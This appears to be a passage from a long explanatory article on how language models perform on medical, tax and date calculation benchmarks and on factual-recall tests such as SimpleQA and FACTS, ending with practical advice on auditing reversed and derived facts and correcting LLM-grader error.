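Doctors use medical calculators to turn facts about a patient into a risk score, a dose or an estimate of something such as kidney function. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 questions based on 55 popular calculators, each question with a patient note. The model has to recall the formula or scoring rules, find the right values in the note, and calculate the result.

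GPT-4 did best of the eight models tested. It got 20.8 per cent of the questions right when it answered immediately, 37.9 per cent when it could reason first, and 50.9 per cent when the prompt also included a worked example for the same calculator. On the 40 questions about doses, it never scored above 40 per cent.

The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by the earliest mistake in each. The figures for GPT-4 are percentages of all its answers:

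| Earliest mistake | Reasoning only | Reasoning and a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or rule | 35% | 20% |
| Wrong value from the note | 19% | 13% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 8% | 16% |

(GPT-4 did the sorting, and agreed with a manual check of 200 cases 89 per cent of the time.)

Arithmetic mistakes doubled when the prompt included a worked example. An answer with the wrong formula counts only as a formula mistake, even if it has other mistakes later. More answers had the right formula with the example, so more could be counted as arithmetic mistakes, and the doubling doesn't show that the example made GPT-4 worse at arithmetic. In one answer to a prompt with the example, GPT-4 wrote the correct formula for LDL cholesterol with the correct values, 215 − 10 − (385 / 5), but gave the result as 142 instead of 128.

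Those scores are old, but a newer experiment also found that recalling formulas is the main difficulty. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) put each calculator's specification in the prompt, which raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from Zhipu AI, from 51.9 to 81.5 per cent. He estimates that recalling the formula accounts for about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13 and finding the right values for 3 to 5.

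GPT-5.2, with thinking, search and other tools, then solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong with its best prompt. If GPT-5.2 would also have solved every question GLM-4.6V got right, it would score about 95 per cent on the whole benchmark.

Missing knowledge may not explain all of the 30 points. Some calculators have several valid versions, such as the original MELD score for liver disease and the later MELD 3.0. The specification identified the version used in the answer key, which would help even a model that knew both.

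### Right answers and wrong answer keys

Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the programs that produced the benchmark's answers. One program misspelled "liver disease", so patients with liver disease got no points for it. Another converted fentanyl patches to an equivalent morphine dose with a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4, which made the dose about 18 times too small. A model that gave the correct dose on a question using that factor would have lost the mark.

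Marking only the final number can also make a model look better than it is. In MedCalc-Bench, most answers from a formula count as correct if they are within 5 per cent of the right figure, so 87 would be an acceptable age for Tesla. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) describes a stricter method, in which a second model checks the formula, the values and the arithmetic separately. In a comparison that Krohn-Grimberghe cites, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7 to 43.6 per cent under step-by-step marking, so nearly a third of its apparently correct answers contained a mistake.

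Most of these questions name the calculator and supply the patient's details, which real requests may not do. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 118 tasks in the vaguer language a doctor might use, such as a request to assess a patient's risk. The models had to decide which calculators to use and look up the patient's details in a hospital database. All 23 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had substantial limitations. They had difficulty choosing all the right calculators and did poorly when they had to query the database repeatedly, so many tasks went wrong before the calculation began.

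### Tax returns

Many lines in a tax return are computed from earlier ones, so one mistake can spoil several later answers. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 51 fictitious US returns. The researchers work at Column Tax, a tax software company, and took the returns from its own product tests. The models received all the taxpayer's details and had to apply the rules and do the arithmetic. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81 per cent of the lines right but only 32 per cent of the complete returns.

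In one common mistake, a model calculates correctly but uses the wrong method. Claude Opus 4 was asked for the tax on $26,000 of taxable income for a head of household. It applied a rate of 10 per cent to the first $16,550 and 12 per cent to the remaining $9,450, for a total of $2,789. The arithmetic is right, but the IRS requires taxpayers with incomes below $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792 for all incomes from $26,000 up to $26,050. The table's figure is $3 higher because it is calculated by applying the same rates to the middle of that range, $26,025.

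When the researchers allowed an error of up to $5 on each line, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 32 to 52 per cent, mostly because this mistake no longer counted against it. Other errors were larger. On a form for a health insurance credit, Gemini 2.5 Flash used a federal poverty level of $15,060 instead of $14,580 and invented some of the line numbers.

Newer models still make many mistakes without tools. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test for the 2025 tax year. Without search or code, GPT-6 got 38 per cent of returns completely right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 40 per cent.

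Tax rules also change. For 2025, most taxpayers can deduct up to $40,000 in state and local taxes. The limit falls by 30 per cent of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. For a taxpayer with an income of $550,000, the limit is $25,000. A model that had learned an earlier year's limit would get this wrong even if its arithmetic were correct.

DAPLab's *TaxLab*, from a Columbia University research group, also tests whether models notice that they lack a fact. It withholds some of the taxpayer's details, which the model must request from a simulated taxpayer. The benchmark has 55 returns for 2025, and the models can consult a collection of IRS guidance. Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64.0 per cent of cases, more than any of the other eight models. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final outcome in 81.8 per cent of cases. Because it got every field right less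 often than Opus 5.5, at least 17.8 per cent of its returns must have had the right outcome but a mistake in the checked fields.

The strongest models' errors were concentrated in a few areas of tax law. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses was 5.2 times its average. If arithmetic were the main problem, the errors should have been spread more evenly. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* gives similar evidence. The top five models all scored above 83 per cent on calculation, its easiest category, while the best score on forms and filings was 73 per cent. This evidence is weaker because the questions differ between categories, so the scores don't compare skills directly.

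### Dates

Some date questions need very few facts. *PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) asked models to add 250 days to a date, which requires only arithmetic and knowledge of the calendar. For example, 250 days after 15 March 2024 is 20 November 2024.

On nine prompts with 100 dates each, GPT-5 scored between 88 and 97 per cent, but Gemini 3 Flash scored between 24 and 100 per cent depending on the prompt. A score from a single prompt would mean little for such a model. Wrong answers were typically off by more than 100 days, so a user who roughly checked them against a calendar would often notice.

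Another task was to work out whether someone who needs 250 days to prepare for an event will be ready in time if they start on a given date. Guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions right. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 54 and 68 per cent on the five prompts that did not ask for reasoning, and 100 per cent on the three that did. It evidently could do the calculation, but usually failed to do it without writing out the steps.

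Written steps don't help as much when the rule is unfamiliar. *SPAN* (2025) asked models to convert dates between different calendars. Although the models usually wrote out their reasoning, their average accuracy was only 34.5 per cent. Models can also miss conditions in the ordinary calendar. *Test of Time* (2024) reports that they often mishandled leap years when counting the days between two dates, and often got the direction wrong when counting the months. Ignoring Tesla's birthday is a similar mistake.

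*Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that date arithmetic is a general skill that carries over from one task to another. Success on the benchmarks it studied depended mainly on knowledge of how time usually works, not on quantitative reasoning. A model that can add 250 days to a date may therefore still get somebody's age wrong, so the two need separate tests.

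### What do search and code change?

Han and colleagues provide the clearest recent comparison. They had models calculate tax returns with and without a web search. They also had models write a program from the official tax forms and instructions, and then used the program to calculate the returns. The table gives the percentage of returns that were completely right:

| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Kimi K3 |
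|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search or code | 38% | 40% | 40% | 6% |
| Web search | 66% | 64% | 48% | not reported |
| Program, untested | 95% | 52.5% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Program, corrected after tests | 100% | 95% | 92.5% | 95% |

(The percentages fit about 50 returns in the first two rows and 40 in the others, so small differences mean little.)

The third row separates errors in the rules from errors in arithmetic. The untested program by Claude Opus 5.5 got almost half of the returns wrong. Because a program adds and multiplies correctly every time, most of these errors must have been in how the model coded the rules. In the last row, the models ran their programs on sample returns with known answers and corrected the mistakes they found. For both Claude models, testing the program reduced errors more than writing it did.

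Code also eliminated near misses, meaning returns that were wrong by no more than $5 on any line. Without search or code, these made up between 10 and 16 per cent of the returns by GPT-6 and the two Claude models.

A program repeats its mistakes for everyone they apply to. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for the 2024 tax year that got 91 per cent of the individual figures right but only 35 per cent of entire returns. The main cause was a single line, which calculated the refund incorrectly for every taxpayer who was due one. Such a mistake does more damage than an occasional slip but is easier to find, since any test return with a refund would reveal it.

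GPT-6's program may contain mistakes despite its perfect score. The test returns used 93 per cent of the program's lines on the tax forms, but only 73 per cent of its branches, the alternative paths for taxpayers in different circumstances. The researchers also compared 50 lines from Claude Opus 5.5's program with a reference program that people had written. They proved 43 equivalent and found differences in the other seven. Claude's program was wrong in six of these. The reference program was wrong in the seventh, where it used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

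### A calculator or a code tool?

A code tool can run any formula, but the model has to supply it. A purpose-built calculator already contains the formula, so the model only has to choose the right calculator and enter the right values. This should prevent more mistakes, and some evidence suggests that it does. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* cites an experiment by Goodell and colleagues on medical calculations. Purpose-built calculators reduced wrong answers from 64 to 4.8 per cent for assistants based on GPT models, and from 88 to 16 per cent for those based on Llama. They worked better than looking up information or running code.

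General code tools help less in broader tests. *E-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on tasks like those in real products. On tasks that required collecting figures and calculating with them, average accuracy rose from 52.9 to 62.3 per cent when the models could run code. Even with code, the most reliable model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded three times out of three on fewer than 70 per cent of all the tasks.

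Letting a model look up the rules doesn't remove every mistake. In the TaxLab test, access to IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by only 7.3 percentage points. A model may fail to find the relevant rule or may apply it to the wrong case.

A wrong input can also pass through a tool unnoticed. Suppose the dose of a medicine is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. A patient who weighs 154 pounds, or about 70 kg, should get about 1,050 mg. If the assistant enters 154 as the weight in kilograms, the calculator returns 2,310 mg. The multiplication is correct, but the user can't tell from the result alone that it is more than twice the proper dose. If the assistant shows the weight and unit it used, the user could notice the mistake.

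### Having a tool and not using it

In the hospital tasks, Zhu and colleagues gave every model a way to run Python, but the models showed a "marked reluctance" to use it for calculations. The AI data company micro1 reports something similar from its test on tax returns, where Gemini 3.1 Pro often relied on its own reasoning instead of code. It did well on simple returns but had trouble with those that needed a lot of calculation. GPT-5.4 ran about 16 commands per return to calculate, check its results and fetch IRS rules, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a single program for the whole return.

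In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how models' decisions about whether to use a tool affected their scores. They tested models without a tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a free choice. In one task, the models had to describe people and things, and the tool was a web search. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched when it had a choice, and it scored 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.83 when it had to search.

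GPT-5.5 had a different problem, which was choosing when to search. It scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it could choose. It would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only where this improved the answer. It searched on 32 per cent of the questions, close to the ideal 39 per cent, so it must often have searched on the wrong ones. Unnecessary searches cost money and can make answers less accurate. When another model, GPT-OSS-120B, could already describe something very accurately, searching made its description less accurate about a third of the time.

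Other models use tools too often. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on tasks that ranged from trivial to almost impossible without a tool. Llama 3.3 70B called a tool 1,482 times on 750 easy tasks. These results may differ from the medical ones because of the models or the tasks. Most of the tasks in Sun and colleagues' study were short and needed at most one call, while the hospital tasks required a series of decisions.

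A company might tell its assistant to use tools sparingly to limit the cost of tool calls. Sun and colleagues found that this instruction also reduced calls on hard tasks. For one small Qwen model, each call saved on a hard task lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much as each call saved on an easy task.

Asking the model to consider first whether it needed a tool could lower its accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent because it wrote that it would use a tool and then didn't produce a valid call. An assistant's statement that it is using a calculator is therefore poor evidence that it used one, and the record of its tool calls is much better.

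### Are these reversal and composition failures?

Many of these errors are ordinary mistakes unrelated to how a model stores facts. A model may copy the wrong value from a patient note, confuse pounds with kilograms or calculate 215 − 10 − 77 as 142, even though its input contains all the facts it needs. People make the same mistakes, and the usual remedies for both people and models are checking the inputs and running tested code.

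Wrong formulas and tax rules are harder to classify. If putting the correct formula or rule in the prompt fixes the answer, the model must have failed to recall it, recalled another version or never learned it. The medical and tax benchmarks can't distinguish these possibilities because they don't separately test whether the formula or rule is in the model's weights. Calderon and colleagues did run such a test for facts from Wikipedia.

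Claude Opus 4.5's results on the planning questions most resemble a composition failure. It could do the whole calculation in writing but often did little better than guessing when it answered immediately. Both dates were in the prompt, so it did not have to recall them, but it still had to use an intermediate result it had not written down. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had the same difficulty when applying a rule to a stored birth month.

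The reversal curse matters when a question identifies an input in the reverse of the order the model learned, for instance by asking for the age of the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* without naming him. Medical and tax benchmarks mostly supply the patient's or taxpayer's details, so a good score on them is almost no evidence that a model can answer such a question.

The Tesla question can involve all of these failures. If a model has both dates in the prompt and writes out the steps but still answers "francium", it has misapplied the rule for ages. If it answers correctly only when it writes out the steps, it has trouble combining facts. If it works out that Tesla was 86 and can give radon's atomic number, but can't name element 86, it has failed on a reverse question.

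## What do existing tests of factual accuracy miss?

The best-known tests of factual accuracy test each fact with one question, in one order, so unlike WikiProfile they can't measure a reversal gap. Some include derived questions, but they either score these together with other questions or let the model search the web, so a wrong answer doesn't show what the model failed to do.

### One question per fact

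*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions that soon became a standard test. People wrote the questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second person then answered each question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers agreed. A separate model grades the tested model's answers.

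SimpleQA's design makes its scores cheap to produce, easy to compare and hard for a developer to dispute. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and from the disagreements the researchers estimated that about 3 per cent of the benchmark was faulty. They also read 300 marked replies and disagreed with the marking model on only two. Answer keys for computed answers are harder to get right, as the errors in MedCalc-Bench showed.

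However, the rule that each question must have a single answer makes many facts unsuitable for reverse questions. Nearly half of SimpleQA's answers are dates or numbers, which seldom identify one person or thing. For example, one question is when Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" was certified Gold. The reverse question, which album was certified Gold on 23 October 2018, might well have several correct answers.

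The rule about difficulty also removes facts that models can recall in only one order, whenever the writer asks in the easier order first. Writers could keep a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong. Suppose a writer had asked who Tom Cruise's mother is, and all four replies were right. The writer would have had to drop the question, and nobody would have gone on to ask who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

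*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions after finding wrong answers and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. It allowed only one question per source page and removed questions that closely resembled each other. This makes the test more varied, but it would also remove one question from any pair that asks for the same fact in opposite directions. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55 per cent right without tools and GPT-5 got 51 per cent. With tools, models were nearly perfect, so the test is of little use for assessing an assistant that can search.

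Two other tests measure what models can recall without tools. Google's FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions on topics that interest many users, with answers in Wikipedia. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers kept only questions that five open models had all failed. Gemini 3 Pro led in December 2025 with 76 per cent. The second test, AA-Omniscience, comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used a program based on GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis runs each one once, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

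### How many of the questions are reversed or derived?

The papers print some of their questions, which gives a rough idea of the mix. The table below sorts 22 of them. They are all the questions in the opening example tables for SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and the two FACTS tests, plus four from the text of the AA-Omniscience paper.

Questions that are not derived are sorted by the subject of the encyclopedia article, manual or textbook passage most likely to state the fact. A question counts as direct if it names that subject and as reverse if that subject is the answer.

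| Test | Direct | Reverse | Derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| FACTS Parametric | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| FACTS Search (with a search tool) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The reverse question in FACTS Parametric is about who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The answer is Tommy Morgan, and the paper cites his Wikipedia article. But an article about the theme song could state the same fact in the other order, so even this label is a guess about the models' training data. The papers also chose their examples to illustrate the tests, and 22 questions are far too few to estimate how common each kind is.

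Haas and colleagues used a model to label all 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified, and it marked 7.3 per cent as needing several steps and 3.7 per cent as needing reasoning. The labels are rough. The researchers give the difference between two dates as an example of reasoning, yet a question about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife is labelled as needing several steps but not reasoning. A question about which drummer opened a taco restaurant in Norco, California, is labelled as needing reasoning, though it looks like an ordinary reverse question.

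If the labels are about right, derived questions hardly affect the score. A model that went from answering half of the 73 multi-step questions correctly to answering none correctly would lose less than 4 points overall. Someone comparing two models could easily attribute a difference that small to chance.

The marking rules suit recalled numbers better than computed ones. Haas and colleagues require an exact match for counts up to 50, but generally accept an error of about 1 per cent for measurements and common counts up to 10,000, and 5 per cent above that. These tolerances are reasonable for the length of a cycle race, but in a tax calculation they would hide a wrong method like the one that made Claude Opus 4's answer wrong by $3. A tolerance is sometimes fair for a computed answer too. One question asks how long P. N. Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India, and the reference answer is 1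 year and 161 days. A model that answered 162 days had the right dates and had probably included the last day. The new marking rules accept this answer, which the original ones marked wrong.

### Derived questions with a search tool

FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that are meant to be hard to answer without looking something up. About half are two-hop questions, made by taking a question about one fact and replacing the name in it with a description. For instance, "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" could become "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". Others need a calculation, such as the sum of three boxers' birth years.

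Every model uses the same search engine. In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 78 per cent. Most models scored much lower on FACTS Parametric, but its questions are different, so comparing the scores doesn't measure how much searching helps.

A wrong answer about Yoko Ono's spouse could mean that the model searched badly, misread a page or failed to connect two facts it had found. The original question about Lennon would help to separate these causes, because a model that can answer it but not the altered version must have had trouble with the description. Cheng and colleagues had the originals for all 932 two-hop questions, but they report one accuracy figure per model for all of FACTS Search, with no separate score for two-hop questions and no comparison with the originals.

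FACTS also includes FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model can answer from a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. Its instructions to question writers ruled out requests that required mathematical or logical reasoning. A model could therefore do well on the test and still be unable to work out a total from an invoice.

BrowseComp comes closest to testing reverse questions deliberately. Its question writers started from an answer and worked backwards to a description that would be hard to trace. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it as 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily checked answers. However, the model has web access, and once it finds the right page it can read the fact in either direction. BrowseComp therefore mainly tests whether a model can keep searching until it finds an obscure page. A good result is useful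 for judging a research assistant, but it doesn't show that the same model could name an obscure composer from memory. BrowseComp is also expensive to run, so the same paper uses a 120-question version.

### What does the model do when it doesn't know?

Two models with the same accuracy can be very different to use. When asked who composed a piece, one may answer "I don't know" while the other gives the wrong name. A plain accuracy score counts both answers as failures.

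SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 were each right about 54 per cent of the time when they gave an answer. But Claude declined to answer 65 per cent of the questions and GPT-5 only 5 per cent, so their overall accuracy was 19 and 51 per cent. Abstentions could also distort a reversal gap, because a model that abstains more often on reverse questions will have lower accuracy on them even if the answers it gives are just as reliable.

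Wei and colleagues discuss combining the grades into one score by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for a wrong answer. A model with a probability q of being right gains an average of q − p(1 − q) points by answering. It should answer only if this is above zero, which requires q to be greater than p / (1 + p). A penalty of 1 sets this threshold at 50 per cent. A penalty of 9 raises it to 90 per cent, which might be more suitable for questions about medicines.

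AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1. It also tells models to say so if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, is

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A separate figure, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, measures guessing:

guessing rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + abstentions)

The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all the answers it gave. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a guessing rate of 59 per cent would give about 24 wrong answers, and one with a rate of 11 per cent would give about 4.

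Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they guess. In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39 per cent, but their guessing rates were 64 and 81 per cent. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro accuracies of 56 and 55 per cent, but index scores of 16 and 33. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's guessing rate was 38 points lower than its predecessor's.

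Current models can also be highly accurate and still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy but guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, gives rates of 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Someone who chose between Astra and Carbon by accuracy alone would pick Astra, which guesses about five times as often when it can't give the right answer.

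The index is also flawed because a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first results. No model came close to refusing everything. More importantly for an auditor, Jackson and colleagues break down their results by subject and not by the form of the question. A model might decline to answer when it can't recall an obscure composer's works, yet confidently name the wrong composer when given a title. The overall guessing rate would not reveal this. Ordinary users also rarely tell an assistant that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one, so it may guess more often for them than in the test.

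### Right once or right every time?

Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found that the index hardly changed, so they normally run it once. But the index can stay stable even when a model answers different questions correctly each time, since gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much a single try can hide. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Within a group, the names, order or layout changed, but the task stayed the same. They gave 18 models six tries at every question and estimated how often a model would be right on four tries at all four questions, 16 answers in a row. Some of the results were:

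| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on one try, but averaged only 86 per cent on all 16. Some drop is inevitable because one mistake means failing the whole group. Mistakes scattered at random would have lowered the average to about 60 per cent, but these were concentrated on particular questions. When one of the 12 best models failed a group, it usually failed only one of the four questions and got the other three right on every try. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

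A test that asked only one question from each of these groups would usually have missed the failure. A test of factual questions could miss failures in the same way, although Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question in WikiProfile made no significant difference on average. Changing the order of a fact alters a question more than any of the variants in *Humanity's First Exam* do, so there is more reason to test it separately.

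These figures don't predict how consistent a model is about facts. The researchers chose questions that models had already got wrong, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors in seeing what was in an image. They also planned a category on dates and calendars, but none of its questions passed all their checks.

The results also depend heavily on the model's settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right for 44.7 per cent of the groups at high effort, but for 8.0 per cent at the lowest setting, where it did no thinking. A company that runs its assistant on a low setting can therefore learn little from leaderboard results for the same model on a high one.

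### Audits of news answers

All of these benchmarks use short answers, and most test a model instead of the product that people use. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested the products in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, and major problems with accuracy in 20 per cent.

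This is better evidence than a SimpleQA score of what news readers receive, because it covers whole answers and the sources the assistants relied on. But it takes far more work, and two journalists can disagree about whether a problem is significant. The assistants have also changed a good deal since 2025.

An audit like this can show that a derived fact is wrong but can't easily show why. If an answer gives the wrong age for a minister, the assistant may have copied it from an old article, recalled the wrong date of birth or failed to account for a birthday still to come that year. The journalists would mark all three as the same inaccuracy, though only the first is a problem with the assistant's sources.

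## How should an audit test reversed and derived facts?

An auditor should ask the model for each fact in both orders, and ask separately for the facts needed to answer each derived question. The auditor can then compare answers fact by fact, which is much more informative than comparing two averages. This doesn't require access to the model's weights or training text.

Suppose a company sells water pumps and has an assistant that answers customers' questions about them. The company's catalogue says that the Delta 40 pump uses filter F-118. A customer who owns the pump will ask which filter it uses, but one who finds an old filter may have only the number printed on it and need to ask which pump it fits. Another customer may want to know what a set of spare parts costs with tax.

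### The register of facts

The auditor first compiles a register of facts, each with its source and the date it was last checked. Two people should check every entry independently, because an error in the register causes the audit to mark correct answers wrong, as happened in MedCalc-Bench. The register should also stay private, because models may score higher on questions that were in their training data, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns. That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU.

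The sample should reflect how often users need each fact and how well known it is. Logs of past questions show what users need, though they leave out people who stopped asking because the answers were bad. Sales figures or page views roughly indicate how well known a fact is. A sample based on need alone would consist mostly of facts about bestselling pumps, and the training data probably states those facts in many wordings. An audit can instead draw 200 well-known facts and 200 little-known ones, then weight the results by how often users ask about each kind. Every fact where an error could hurt somebody, such as a pump's maximum pressure, should go into a separate list.

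The auditor also has to decide which order counts as direct. For a company's own facts, the order in its catalogue is the natural choice. For public facts, Calderon and colleagues used the order in the Wikipedia article. Both are guesses about the text the model learned from, and wrong guesses make the gap between direct and reversed accuracy look smaller. If a fifth of the labels are the wrong way round, a true gap of 10 points will look like 6.

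### Writing the questions

Here is a set of questions for the pump assistant, with VAT at 21 per cent:

| Kind | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which filter does the Delta 40 use? | F-118 |
| Reverse | Which pump uses filter F-118? | Delta 40 |
| Input | What does filter F-118 cost before VAT? | €18 |
| Input | What does seal kit S-27 cost before VAT? | €32 |
| Input | What does a litre of pump oil cost before VAT? | €10 |
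| Rule | What is the total with VAT for items at €18, €32 and €10? | €72.60 |
| Derived | What do filter F-118, seal kit S-27 and a litre of pump oil cost in total with VAT? | €72.60 |

The input questions must test each fact the derived question requires, in the direction it requires. If a customer asks what "the filter for my Delta 40" costs, the assistant needs to know which filter that is as well as its price, so the auditor also has to ask the direct question, "Which filter does the Delta 40 use?" If the customer asks for the maximum pressure of "the pump that uses F-118", the auditor has to ask the reverse question, "Which pump uses F-118?"

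Every question needs a single right answer or a list of acceptable ones. Calderon and colleagues dropped a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous, and kept only 2,150 of 5,000 candidates. An auditor who does the same should collect more than twice as many facts as the test requires. But customers will also ask which pump a filter fits, and often it fits several. In that case it is better to keep the fact, list the acceptable answers, and decide before the test whether a reply must name one pump or all of them.

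Auditors should ask open-ended questions, since a list of options can hide a reversal failure. They should also ask each question in a new conversation. Otherwise the assistant could read the price of the filter in its own earlier reply instead of recalling it.

### Testing the product and then its parts

The first run should use the product exactly as customers get it, with its usual instructions, search tool and level of thinking. This is the only run that measures what customers experience. Later runs change one thing at a time to find out why the assistant failed:

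| Run | Search and other tools | Thinking | Source page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As customers use it | as usual | as usual | no |
| Without tools | off | as usual | no |
| Without tools or thinking | off | off | no |
| With the source supplied | off | as usual | yes |

If the reversal gap is small in the first run and large in the second, search is making up for a weakness in the model's stored knowledge, and customers will notice that weakness whenever search fails. If the gap grows again in the third run, thinking was also helping, as it did for GPT-5. If the assistant still answers incorrectly in the fourth run, the problem is in how it reads or uses the fact, and better search won't help.

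Customers usually can't switch off an assistant's tools, so the auditor needs the company's help or access to the same model through the developer's programming interface. Testers can't switch off thinking in some models. The International Network warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so a result from the programming interface may not hold for the product.

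The auditor should ask the assistant each question several times, perhaps five. The score depends heavily on how many right answers the auditor requires. An assistant with a 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would score 99 per cent if one right answer in five were enough, 68 per cent if it needed at least three, and 8 per cent if it needed all five. Three out of five is a reasonable standard for measuring the gap. The share of questions answered correctly all five times is also worth reporting, since most customers ask only once.

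Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering a model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, to reduce the number of tries needed, because this changes the model under test. It can also make the results less precise. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero turns a slight tendency towards the right or wrong answer into a certainty, which triples the part of the variance that repeats cannot remove.

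### Checking the grader

Another language model will usually mark the replies, and it will make mistakes. Let q₁ be the share of right replies that it marks as right, and q₀ the share of wrong replies that it marks as wrong. If the assistant's true accuracy is θ, its expected score is

score = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for θ:

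θ = (score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

To estimate q₁ and q₀, people mark a sample of the same replies. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten right and ten wrong replies, then marking more of whichever kind adds more to the uncertainty.

An audit of reversed facts needs separate estimates of the grader's error rates for direct and reverse questions. Reverse questions more often have several acceptable answers, and a grader may reject a correct one that is missing from its list. Suppose the assistant's true accuracy is 80 per cent in both orders, and the grader marks 95 per cent of wrong replies as wrong in both. If it accepts 98 per cent of right replies to direct questions but only 90 per cent of right replies to reverse questions, the scores will be 79.4 and 73.0 per cent, a false gap of 6.4 points. Correcting each score with its own error rates brings both back to 80 per cent.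 Correcting both with the average error rates widens the false gap to 7.2 points.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions. The grader was much less reliable on one model's replies than on the other's, so a correction that used the same error rates for both gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

More AI graders are a poor substitute for human checking. When Calderon and colleagues compared graders from Google and OpenAI, the two agreed on 98.2 per cent of replies, but graders can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI graders on a language-understanding task gave only about as much information as two independent ones. In an audit of a few hundred facts, people can read one reply for every question the grader marks as failed, plus a random sample of those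 it marks as passed.

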